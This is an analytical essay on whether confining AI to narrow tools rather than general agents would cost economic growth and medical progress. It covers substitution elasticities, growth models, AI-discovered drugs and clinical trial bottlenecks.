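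The three economists adopt the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI is best suited to problems with too many combinations to try them all, a goal clear enough to train on, and plenty of real or simulated data. AlphaFold's problem met all these conditions. The search for new crystals by GNoME, another DeepMind system, met them too. GNoME assessed more than two million candidate structures and picked out 380,000 as stable. A tools-only policy would keep systems of this kind, which by this account have been AI's most helpful contribution to science so far.

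A good search can still turn up poor candidates. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to train a model to search for materials that can pull carbon dioxide out of the air. Critics said that the proposed materials had trouble binding the gas, and one wished that the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". One of the model's makers replied that the project was meant to try out methods and find new questions, not to identify materials conclusively.

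Agrawal and colleagues call the missing ingredient judgement, the ability to see what matters, weigh conflicting aims and guess at causes when data are scarce. They illustrate the division of labour with a study of judges by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. A defendant's face predicted whether a judge would release him before trial, but nobody knew which features mattered. An algorithm altered mug shots step by step to make release more likely, and people who compared the pairs noticed that the faces had become better groomed and fuller. The algorithm found a pattern that no person would have seen, and people turned it into a testable hypothesis.

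If people keep making the judgements, agents can take over only part of the research, and a tools-only policy loses less than Benjamin Jones's largest multiples imply. Agrawal and colleagues assume that people will keep this role for about ten years, but they don't demonstrate it. Their own evidence shows how quickly the assumption could fail. They treat the ARC puzzles, in which the solver must guess a rule from two or three examples, as a model case of human judgement. Leading AI systems scored about 9% in early 2024 and 87.5% by the end of that year. On a harder version, they had reached 54% by January 2026, against 60% for a typical person. Agrawal and colleagues still expect a gap between AI and people to remain across the full range of human judgement.

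Their account also differs somewhat from a tools-only future. It includes chatbots that suggest hypotheses and systems that read the literature, which a strict policy would forbid. Their scientists also have to learn to use the tools. In a companion model, better AI raises productivity more where a larger share of scientists has AI skills. The need for skills is a real constraint, since a study they cite found that the median AI model scientists used in 2024 was 26 times smaller than the median model released that year. General agents would ease this constraint because they could choose and run the specialised tools themselves.

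### When ideas get harder to find

The speed-ups described so far apply when the AI arrives. The pace after that depends on φ (phi), another parameter in Benjamin Jones's model, which describes how past progress affects the next step. If φ is below 1, the same research effort yields a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The first burst of growth then fades. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 both for the economy as a whole and for Moore's Law, the long rise in the number of transistors on a chip.

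Suppose φ is −1, an invented value at which each doubling of the technology level cuts the percentage gain from a given research effort to a quarter. Technology then grows steadily at 2% a year only if research effort grows at 4% a year. If AI makes research 2.25 times as productive in a one-time, permanent step, growth jumps to 4.5%, falls to 3.2% after ten years and 2.7% after twenty, and eventually returns to 2%. Technology ends up 50% more advanced than it would have been and stays that far ahead.

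The fading also narrows the gap between tools and agents. With the same φ, a one-time 1.44-fold speed-up in research leaves technology 20% more advanced in the long run, and a tenfold speed-up leaves it a little over three times as advanced. Research with the tenfold speed-up is initially about seven times as fast as research with the smaller one, but its technology ends up only 2.6 times as advanced.

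*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists the main objections to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find: ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or new technologies may be less disruptive than old ones. Part of the dispute is about what to count. The best-known study, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2020, measures the percentage growth that each researcher produces and finds it falling in one field after another. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this is a demanding standard. In semiconductors, each researcher adds more in absolute terms than before, even though the percentage has fallen.

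AI may also change which ideas scientists look for. A study of 41 million papers by Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't, but that AI-assisted research covers an almost 5% narrower range of topics. AI may not have caused either difference, since more ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt it. But if AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, they will use up the easy ideas there sooner.

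AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's finding that, after AlphaFold 2 appeared, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures. The same paper describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which modest AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find, because it makes it easier to work in familiar areas. Very capable AI leads scientists to explore new areas, which spreads knowledge more thinly and can slow growth. If Gans is right, more powerful AI isn't always better for growth, though he has not measured the effect.

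The effect of agents on research would probably grow over time rather than being a one-time speed-up. As long as research needs people, the number of human researchers limits how fast research effort can grow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that once artificial researchers match human ones, more computing power means more research, and that this could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

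This is most likely to happen in AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what follows if AI takes over that field completely. Better AI then supplies more research effort, which produces better AI. Progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1, and fades because of diminishing returns if they are below 1. The paper cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

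The paper concedes that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow progress. Under a tools-only policy, the law would reserve some of those tasks for people, so the loop could not be fully automated. That loop might account for much of the difference between tools and agents, but Tegmark and Aguirre would hardly count its absence as a loss, since they want to prevent this kind of runaway AI.

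## Do the bottlenecks really bind?

The modest gains in the last two sections depend on an elasticity of substitution (σ) well below 1. At σ = 0.3, perfecting all cognitive work instead of only research made the economy 17% richer if displaced workers stayed idle. At 0.5 the difference would be about 45%, and at 0.7 it would be 140%. Economists have published estimates across this whole range and well above it. Nobody has measured how far extra work by AI can make up for scarce work by people, which is the elasticity used in the formula.

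### Machines and workers in factories

Most of the evidence concerns capital and labour. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared American factories in places with different wages. Factories have a reason to use more machinery per worker where labour costs more, and how much more they use shows how easily machines can replace people. But advanced factories may themselves raise local wages, which would confuse cause and effect. Oberfield and Raval therefore used wage differences with other origins, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers regardless of the local factories.

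Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.3 to 0.5 within a single plant. The elasticity was higher for manufacturing as a whole, at 0.5 to 0.7, because when wages rise, factories that rely on machines can undercut those that rely on people and win their customers. This shift between plants accounts for about a third of total substitution. An earlier version of the paper, Oberfield and Raval (2014), put the figure for manufacturing at about 0.7 and found much higher values in poorer countries.

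Some earlier estimates are higher. Oberfield and Raval list values of up to 1.6, the top of Thomas Piketty's range. They also cite a 1978 proof that historical figures for output, inputs and prices can't by themselves separate substitution from technical change. If firms buy more machines per worker as wages rise, for example, they may be reacting to the wages, or the machines may have improved.

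Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on this literature. They cite a review of many studies that put the average at 0.3, and a 2025 paper by Alwyn Young that found 0.4 to 0.5 by modelling how American industries combine capital, labour and purchased inputs. They treat all such figures as an upper limit on σ. The capital–labour elasticity includes the substitution that occurs when machines take over workers' tasks, as when a warehouse replaces its packers with a robot. σ must be lower because it measures only how far more of one task, such as packing, can make up for less of another, such as loading the lorries.

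That reasoning is sound, but an upper limit is informative only if it is low. Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, studied nine European countries from 1996 to 2020 and separated computing equipment and intellectual property from traditional capital. Traditional capital complemented labour, as in the American factories, but computing equipment and intellectual property together substituted for it, with an elasticity above 1. If AI behaves more like software than like traditional machinery, the upper limit is above 1, and σ could as easily be 0.9 as 0.3.

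The closest thing to a direct measurement is *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a September 2026 paper by Luduvice and Pinheiro, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. They model AI as a separate kind of capital in the American economy and estimate an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI and the combination of skilled workers and their equipment, which makes the two only weak complements. At that value, the exponent in Jones and Tonetti's formula would be about 8, compared with 0.43 at σ = 0.3.

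Their series for AI chips was too short to use, so they used investment in computers and peripherals instead, and the parts of the estimate specific to AI cover only the years from 2013. The 0.89 therefore describes how firms have combined skilled staff with computer hardware, mostly before anyone could hand a day's work to an AI agent. It also doesn't imply large gains soon. In their model, halving the price of AI hardware increases the stock of that hardware by 89% but increases output by only 1%, because AI has a weight of 2.4% in the part of production that uses it.

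### Co-authors as weak links

For research, Benjamin Jones's preferred θ of −1 comes from a study of teams that he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019), a team's less-cited members predict the impact of its papers and patents better than its more-cited members do. The team's impact is typically close to the harmonic average of the members' individual scores. If one author scores 100 and the other 10, the harmonic average is about 18 and the ordinary average is 55.

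This is good evidence that weak links matter in research, but the links are people, not tasks. A project with a little-cited partner may have been modest from the start, rather than an ambitious one that the partner held back. According to the same abstract, scientists and inventors in every field tend to team up with people of similar standing, so very uneven teams are unusual. Nobody has observed a team in which one member is a thousand times as productive as the rest, which is the sort of case the AI models describe.

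The factory studies have the same limitation. They use the small wage differences between American cities to estimate an elasticity, which may not hold for thousandfold differences.

### Computers' shrinking share of income

Computing is the only input that has become cheaper on anything like that scale. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones as saying that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its owner is not 100 million times as productive. In the abstract of his essay, Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which ones to invert.

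In the late 1990s, computers' share of all income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. Since then it has fallen to 3.0%. As an input gets cheaper, its share falls if σ is below 1, as design's did in the laboratory, and rises if σ is above 1, because buyers switch to it from everything else. The decline since 2000 therefore points to a σ below 1.

The fall in computers' share is much weaker evidence of how far σ is below 1. Suppose computing has become a thousand times cheaper relative to other inputs since 2000 (an invented round number). If computers had kept to the same tasks and σ were 0.3, their share would have dropped from 4.3% to about 0.04%. The actual share of 3.0% would fit a σ of about 0.95.

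In Jones and Tonetti's model, computers' share held up because they kept taking over new tasks. This is plausible, since computers took over much of the work of travel agents, for example. But it means we can't tell from the chart whether bottlenecks are strong and computers spread quickly to new tasks, or bottlenecks are weak and computers spread slowly. The difference matters for a tools-only policy because, if bottlenecks are weak, later improvements would have kept much of their value even if computers had been confined to the tasks they did in 2000. The figures also come from a December 2024 release, before most of the spending on AI data centres.

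### If AI did all remote work

Matthew Barnett thinks σ is probably well above 1. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), he asks how much larger the American economy would be if AI could do everything that people can do from home with a computer. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o identify which tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor-sponsored database of occupations, could be done remotely. It classed 34% as remote, and he checked a small random sample by hand.

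Most jobs mix remote and in-person tasks, so AI would do part of the work and a person would do the rest. The five most important tasks were all remote in only about 13% of occupations. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, entirely from home. Barnett suspects that their figure is higher because people accept lower standards in a pandemic.

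He then multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, the equivalent of tens of billions of digital workers in data centres, and assumes that about half of the displaced people move into in-person work. In his cautious case, σ is 0.5 and the economy roughly doubles. With his 34% and a σ of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives almost the same answer: a gain of 52% if the displaced workers stay idle and about 90% if half of them move. With their own σ of 0.3, the gain would be 50% if half of them move, so the two sides disagree mainly about σ.

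Barnett considers a σ of 0.5 unrealistically low. He takes it from studies of how people trade off food against other goods, since little is harder to replace than food. His main evidence for a higher value is the pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers moved their work home in 2020, and GDP fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He argues that GDP would have fallen far more if in-person work had been hard to replace, and that much of the actual fall may have come from people who stopped working altogether. Fitting his equation to data since 2008 gives a σ of 12.9, which he says deserves "a huge grain of salt".

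He also looks at skilled and unskilled labour, as a rough stand-in for remote and in-person work. A review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between them found that most lay between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be nearer 4 once publication bias was corrected for. Luduvice and Pinheiro's estimate of 2.7, for a similar division of the workforce, fits that range. But an office can often replace one graduate with two school-leavers, while remote workers such as programmers can't replace a plumber, however many are hired.

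In his optimistic case, which he thinks more likely, σ is 10 and the economy grows more than tenfold. If nobody changes jobs, his equation gives the following levels of output, with today's set at 1.

| σ | 10 times as much remote work | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 31 | 300 |

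Whether σ stays above 1 while remote work grows a thousandfold matters much more than whether it is 4 or 10. According to a published reply to Barnett, it may not stay above 1. The reply's example is an economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Both use remote and on-site work, but the bricklaying firm can hardly replace one with the other. At first the overall σ is about 10. As remote work becomes cheap, spending shifts towards the on-site work that nothing can replace, and σ falls below 1. In one version, output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level, whereas Barnett's equation would give 300 times.

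The reply also disputes the evidence from the pandemic. The tasks people took home were the ones that moved most easily, and government stimulus propped up output. An accountant working from home shows that accounting didn't need an office, but not that more accounting can replace a nurse. An elasticity of 0.5 isn't a safe lower limit either, since some studies of how American industries swap one purchased input for another find elasticities close to zero.

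Barnett anticipated part of this. He wrote that output may have held up because far more work could be done remotely than anyone had thought, in which case AI could take over more of the economy and the gains would still be very large. But a larger remote share doesn't make up for a low σ. At σ = 0.5, raising that share from 34% to Dingel and Neiman's 46% raises the limit on output from 1.5 to 1.9 times today's level. His tenfold growth needs a σ of at least about 1, and evidence from the pandemic can't establish that for the work that stayed on site.

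### Could automation outrun the models?

Even if σ is low, machines might take over the remaining tasks much faster than in the past. Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth but objects that little in their forecast is specific to AI.

In the economists' model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey expects firms to aim their research at whichever task is holding them up, because that is most profitable. The economists could answer that firms had the same incentive in 1950, so the historical pace of automation already reflects it. They also assume that machines will tend to take over tasks with high labour costs next. If Coey is right, though, both narrow tools and agents would benefit, because developers could build each new tool for the current bottleneck, as long as the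 policy allowed AI in that field.

Coey would also add digital workers to the model. Their numbers would grow with investment, while the human workforce grows slowly. Jones and Tonetti already let a machine fully replace a person at any task the machine can do, so a digital worker is in effect a machine that can do many tasks, and the open question is how soon it can do them.

He also objects that the model treats machines and people as pure rivals within each task. An AI system that talks an electrician through an unfamiliar wiring job speeds up her work, which is the bottleneck, without replacing her. Jones and Tonetti would probably split the job into diagnosis, which the AI does, and wiring, which she still does by hand at her usual speed. The benefit is real under either description, and a policy that allowed chatbots but not agents would preserve it.

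The economists have less to say about AI that improves itself, because their model has a single stock of ideas and can't represent AI research separately. Their best answer is the fast simulation, based on the computer industry. They sum up the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas in one number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. It is 0.95 in the run that continues past patterns and 2.06 in the fast run, yet even in the fast run the explosion takes about 40 years. They approximate the number as

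(0.5% + x/(1−σ)) ÷ 3%

where x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate.

With σ at 0.3, raising x from the historical 1.7% to the computer industry's 4% roughly doubles the result. The result also roughly doubles if x stays at 1.7% and σ rises to 0.7, the top of Oberfield and Raval's range. Jones and Tonetti don't report that second case, and refitting the model to the same history would change other parameters too. Still, the calculation suggests that a moderate error in σ could matter as much as a large change in the speed of automation.

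Coey adds that AI may alter the parameters of research, for instance by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier results. Data from before AI can't refute this, but Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them into a working model. In slides from February 2026, Charles Jones notes that electricity, semiconductors and the internet also transformed how people worked, yet American growth stayed near 2% a year throughout. He suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next of them. He calls this view pessimistic but possible, and expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did.

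Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began applying what they had learned on one task to others, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. Bayesian Investor also expects robots by about 2030 and argues that once they can do every task that growth requires, σ will stop mattering, because the remaining weak links will no longer be human labour.

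Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in American private business in 2023. To cut that to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, roughly eight times the rate in the computer industry. The blog's main evidence is METR's chart of how long a task AI systems can complete, and similar trends on other benchmarks of cognitive work. To extend the claim to physical work, it cites two robotics papers and argues that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. These are reasonable grounds for expecting robots to take over physical work, but they don't show robots already replacing workers such as electricians.

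The blog is partly right about σ. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes at any σ once machines can do every task. But Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the next limits, and a low σ would make an energy shortage as restrictive as a shortage of electricians. Machines could build more power stations, though, so the energy shortage would delay growth without capping it.

Firms may not need to automate a scarce step if they can redesign the work to avoid it. Grocers once employed assistants to fetch every item from behind a counter, until self-service shops left the fetching to customers. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, such as tilling a field by hand, then with an ox and then with a satellite-guided tractor, but not for dropping the task altogether. When Oberfield and Raval let the available technology shift in response to wages, the elasticity rises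 to somewhere between their main estimate and 1, which gives some idea of how much flexibility firms gain over time. So bottlenecks loosen as firms find new methods, but on this evidence they don't disappear.

Redesign can also make the remaining human work more valuable. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American policy group EIG, notes that after cash machines spread, banks reorganised tellers' work and demand for it grew. The essay warns against judging a job by the average share of its tasks that AI can do, because two jobs with the same average can differ greatly in which tasks are left.

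Jones gives the example of radiologists. Reading scans is only part of their job, so there are more of them today, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones argues that automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise the pay for doing the rest. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

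## Would narrow tools deliver the promised medical progress?

A narrow tool can now do much of radiologists' reading, though radiologists have kept their jobs. In *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported breast screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software scored each mammogram for risk and sent most of them to a single radiologist. Radiologists using the software caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload.

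For every 1,000 women with breast cancer, screening with the tool would detect the disease in about 67 more. It is not yet clear whether those women will live longer, because the results cover detection and not survival. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A tools-only policy would keep this software as long as medicine was a permitted field. But most of the medical progress that advocates of tools promise would have to come from new treatments, which take far longer to reach patients than better ways of reading scans.

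### From a target to a treated patient

Drug developers first choose a *target*, usually a protein they think drives a disease, and then look for a molecule that acts on it. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives the average time for each stage.

| Stage | Average time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | Scientists choose a target and find a molecule |
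| Preclinical testing | 1 year | They test it in cells and animals |
| Phase I | 1.5 years | 20 to 100 people take it, to check safety and dose |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see if it seems to work |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | 300 to 3,000 patients take it, to compare it with the alternatives |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 years | The regulator reviews the evidence |

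The stages add up to 13.5 years. These are older figures, and trials have probably become slower since. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that total development time in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, partly because companies struggled to enrol patients and left longer gaps between trials.

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* that developing a new drug costs $173 million on average. Including the cost of failed drugs raises this to $516 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere during the wait raises it to $879 million. Waiting therefore accounts for about 40% of the total. Other estimates are as high as $2.8 billion, a figure based on confidential data from ten large companies.

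AI has shortened the first stage, discovery, the most. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find both targets and molecules, says it went from a chosen target to a drug candidate in about 18 months, for roughly $2.6 million. If every drug were discovered that quickly, the whole process would take 10.5 years instead of 13.5, and it would still take nine years if discovery were instant.

Insilico's leading drug, rentosertib, has followed this pattern. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and it entered Phase I in 2021. Phase III began in September 2026 with about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, who will take the drug or a placebo for a year. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. By then, testing in people will have taken about eight years, more than five times as long as discovery.

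### How AI-designed drugs have fared

No regulator has yet approved an AI-discovered drug, at least in the United States. Rentosertib has the most interesting result so far. Its Phase IIa trial divided 71 patients into four groups, three on different doses and one on placebo. After 12 weeks, the volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. That is encouraging for a disease in which lungs normally get steadily worse, but each group had only about 18 people.

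Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In a head-to-head trial, it also outperformed Sotyktu, an approved drug of the same type, as Taylor (2026) reported in *Takeda's TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*. The American regulator, the FDA, should decide on approval by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

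Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug depends on how the term is defined. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target that scientists already knew. Nimbus's head of research says he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug". The label hardly matters for a tools-only policy, because the policy would allow this kind of software.

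There have been failures too. Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped its lead drug in 2025 when early signs that it worked did not hold up. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026) recounts in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

*The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* cites the best-known count of successes, by Jayatunga and colleagues. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that finished Phase I, 21 succeeded, compared with a historical rate of about half. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the normal rate. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives a more favorable comparison from the data firm PitchBook, which puts the current industry average for Phase II at 29%. Ten drugs are too few to show which reading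 is right, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

A newer count from the IQVIA Institute, a health data organisation, shows a similar pattern. Roland reports that AI-assisted drugs at small companies had a Phase I success rate of 75%, well above that of similar companies without AI, but found no difference in Phase II. Too few of the drugs have been through Phase III for a comparison.

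Phase I trials mostly test the molecule itself, while Phase II trials mostly test the idea that acting on its target will help patients. A molecule can reach its target, stay in the blood long enough and do no harm, yet still fail to help the patient because the target has little to do with the disease. Santoro (2026) argues that AI has largely solved the problem of designing molecules but made very little progress on choosing the right targets, because chemistry has firm rules and plentiful data while the causes of most diseases are only partly known. The Phase I advantage may also be partly due to selection. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the argument that most AI companies have picked well-understood targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

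Raising the Phase I success rate alone reduces trial spending per successful drug only modestly. Santoro gives average costs of $4 million for a Phase I trial, $13 million for Phase II and at least $20 million for Phase III. Suppose half of all drugs pass Phase I, 40% of those pass Phase II, 58% of those pass Phase III, and none fail at review, though a few do in practice. Companies then spend about $125 million on trials for each drug that succeeds. Raising the Phase I rate to 87.5% increases a drug's chance of success by three-quarters, but trial spending per success falls only to about $110 million because more drugs go on to fail in the more expensive later phases. Doubling the Phase II rate instead would cut spending per success to about $80 million.

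Some companies are now building narrow tools for that problem. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026) describes firms that simulate a trial to predict whether the real one will fail. If the predictions prove accurate, a tools-only policy would keep much of the benefit that matters most to drug companies.

*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that a recent paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". That is a fair description, but the record mostly reflects old AI. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and rentosertib is older than ChatGPT. Because trials take years, a molecule that a general agent designed today would be unlikely to reach patients before the mid-2030s unless something also shortened the trials.

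### What agents could speed up and tools could not

The obstacles between an idea and a treated patient fall into three groups: those that narrow tools can ease, those that need general labour, and those that neither tools nor agents would remove quickly. A tools-only policy gives up only the progress that agents could make on the second group.

| Obstacle | Narrow tools | General agents |
|---|---|---|
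| Predicting protein shapes, designing molecules, reading scans | Ease it | Ease it, often by running the same tools |
| Matching patients to trials, drafting submissions | Ease it | Ease it |
| Negotiating with hospitals, chasing enrolment, monitoring trial data | Ease small parts | Could do most of it |
| Nursing patients, building drug factories | Little help | Can plan it, but need people or robots |
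| Waiting for a disease to develop | Help only by finding earlier signs | The same |
| Consent, regulation, patents | Little help | Little help |

Agents have the clearest advantage in the third row. Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, expects AI to help with the easy parts of drug trials, such as statistics and medical writing. He doubts that it will help with "the big stuff", meaning opening a trial at hundreds or thousands of sites around the world and handling the negotiation, enrolment and monitoring. He is describing the kind of AI that companies now use in trials. Much of the work he lists consists of emails, contracts, phone calls and spreadsheets, which a capable general agent could handle.

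The loss in the fourth row is, at least at first, smaller than it looks. An agent can hire a nurse but can't draw blood itself, and the mammography trial shows that a narrow tool can also free up scarce staff.

Dario Amodei and Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster clinical trials, disagree about how much time trials would still take. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need a huge trial to see the effect. Better drugs would need less testing, and he thinks the whole process could take about a year. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months.

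In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. Her example is osteoporosis. Scientists can predict unusually well from rats whether a drug will strengthen human bones, and 84% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, against an average of 58% for all diseases. Yet each trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

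Zasocitinib supports both of them. The gap between 70% and 12% of patients with clear skin is so large that a few dozen patients would have been enough to show that the pill beats a placebo, as Amodei's argument implies. Yet HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that Takeda gathered Phase III data on nearly 3,000 people. Trials are this large partly to detect rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

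Agents couldn't shorten the osteoporosis trials in Teslo's example, which have to wait for bones to break, but they could still help by making the trials cheaper. The trials cost roughly $50,000 to $60,000 per participant, and a good part of that presumably pays for administration. If they cost less, more companies would run them. There is better evidence for the effect of shorter trials. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that getting a treatment to market a year earlier raises research investment by 7% to 23%, because more of the patent is left to run. A year saved in trials is usually worth more to a company than a year saved before the patent begins, so agents have an advantage that counting the years saved would miss.

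Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by using a *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. For example, they can measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Narrow tools may be good at finding such signs, but getting a regulator to accept one is slower. The effort to qualify bone density took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque procedure more than any scientific difficulty. An agent could collect the data from dozens of companies, but the companies would have to agree to share it.

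Early signs can also mislead. *AI-designed drug also slowed biological aging, study finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age, were applied to 43 patients from the rentosertib trial, and all six showed younger ages after 12 weeks of treatment. Nobody knows whether those patients will live longer. A drug might change what the clocks measure without slowing ageing, and finding out would take decades with or without general agents.

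The tools also depend on trials. As Teslo points out, AI systems for drug discovery have learned mostly from cells and animals, and predicting what happens in people takes data from people. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* says that much of the data needed for diseases of old age doesn't exist yet and will accumulate only as fast as people grow old. If agents sped up early trials, they would therefore also improve the narrow tools.

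Regulation belongs in the last group because a government can reform it under either policy. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been told. Industry leaders told Teslo that patients there begin treatment about twice as fast as in the United States. Some drugs also fail for commercial reasons that no kind of AI would change. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, citing the physician Emilia Javorsky, gives the example of new antibiotics, which make little money because doctors have to use them sparingly.

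### Is the world economy too small?

In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the main obstacle lies outside medical research. They write that extending lives past the age of 120 will require technologies such as molecular repair of cells, and that only a much larger economy could supply the materials, factories and distribution. They want "highly agentic AIs" to build that economy. Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments for such systems, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

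Their best example is the MRI scanner. Nobody could have built one in 1925, whatever the research budget. It needs liquid helium to cool its magnets, sensitive radio electronics to pick up faint signals and a cheap computer to turn the signals into a picture. Industry couldn't supply all of these until the 1970s, and it developed most of them for other purposes.

The scanner example shows that medicine depends on other industries. It doesn't show that medicine needs general agents, because those industries developed with narrow machines, which account for most automation since 1950. The example is therefore mainly an argument against a rule that confines AI to medicine and a few sciences, because that rule would keep AI out of the next industry to support medicine the way the helium plant does.

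Penicillin supports Barnett and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it remained a laboratory curiosity until wartime engineers worked out how to brew it in bulk, using skills from the manufacture of explosives, aviation fuel and rubber. The delay was industrial, as Barnett and colleagues say, but it ended when governments at war spent heavily on production, not when the economy had become several times larger. A tools-only society could do the same for a treatment it badly wanted.

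Barnett and colleagues' argument is strongest for the radical treatments they have in mind. A psoriasis pill doesn't require a new industry, and neither do most of the cancer drugs now in trials. If, for illustration, cell repair required an economy ten times as large as today's, reaching that size would take 116 years at 2% annual growth and 24 years at 10%. The tools-only policy would then deprive almost everyone now alive of the chance of a much longer life. Barnett and colleagues don't say how large the economy would have to be, or how they know that these treatments would work.

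Amodei also believes narrow tools are not enough, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks medicine is short of talent. He uses "marginal returns to intelligence" to mean how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and lists five things that limit those returns: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. His list doesn't include the size of the economy, though the first item covers slow construction of equipment.

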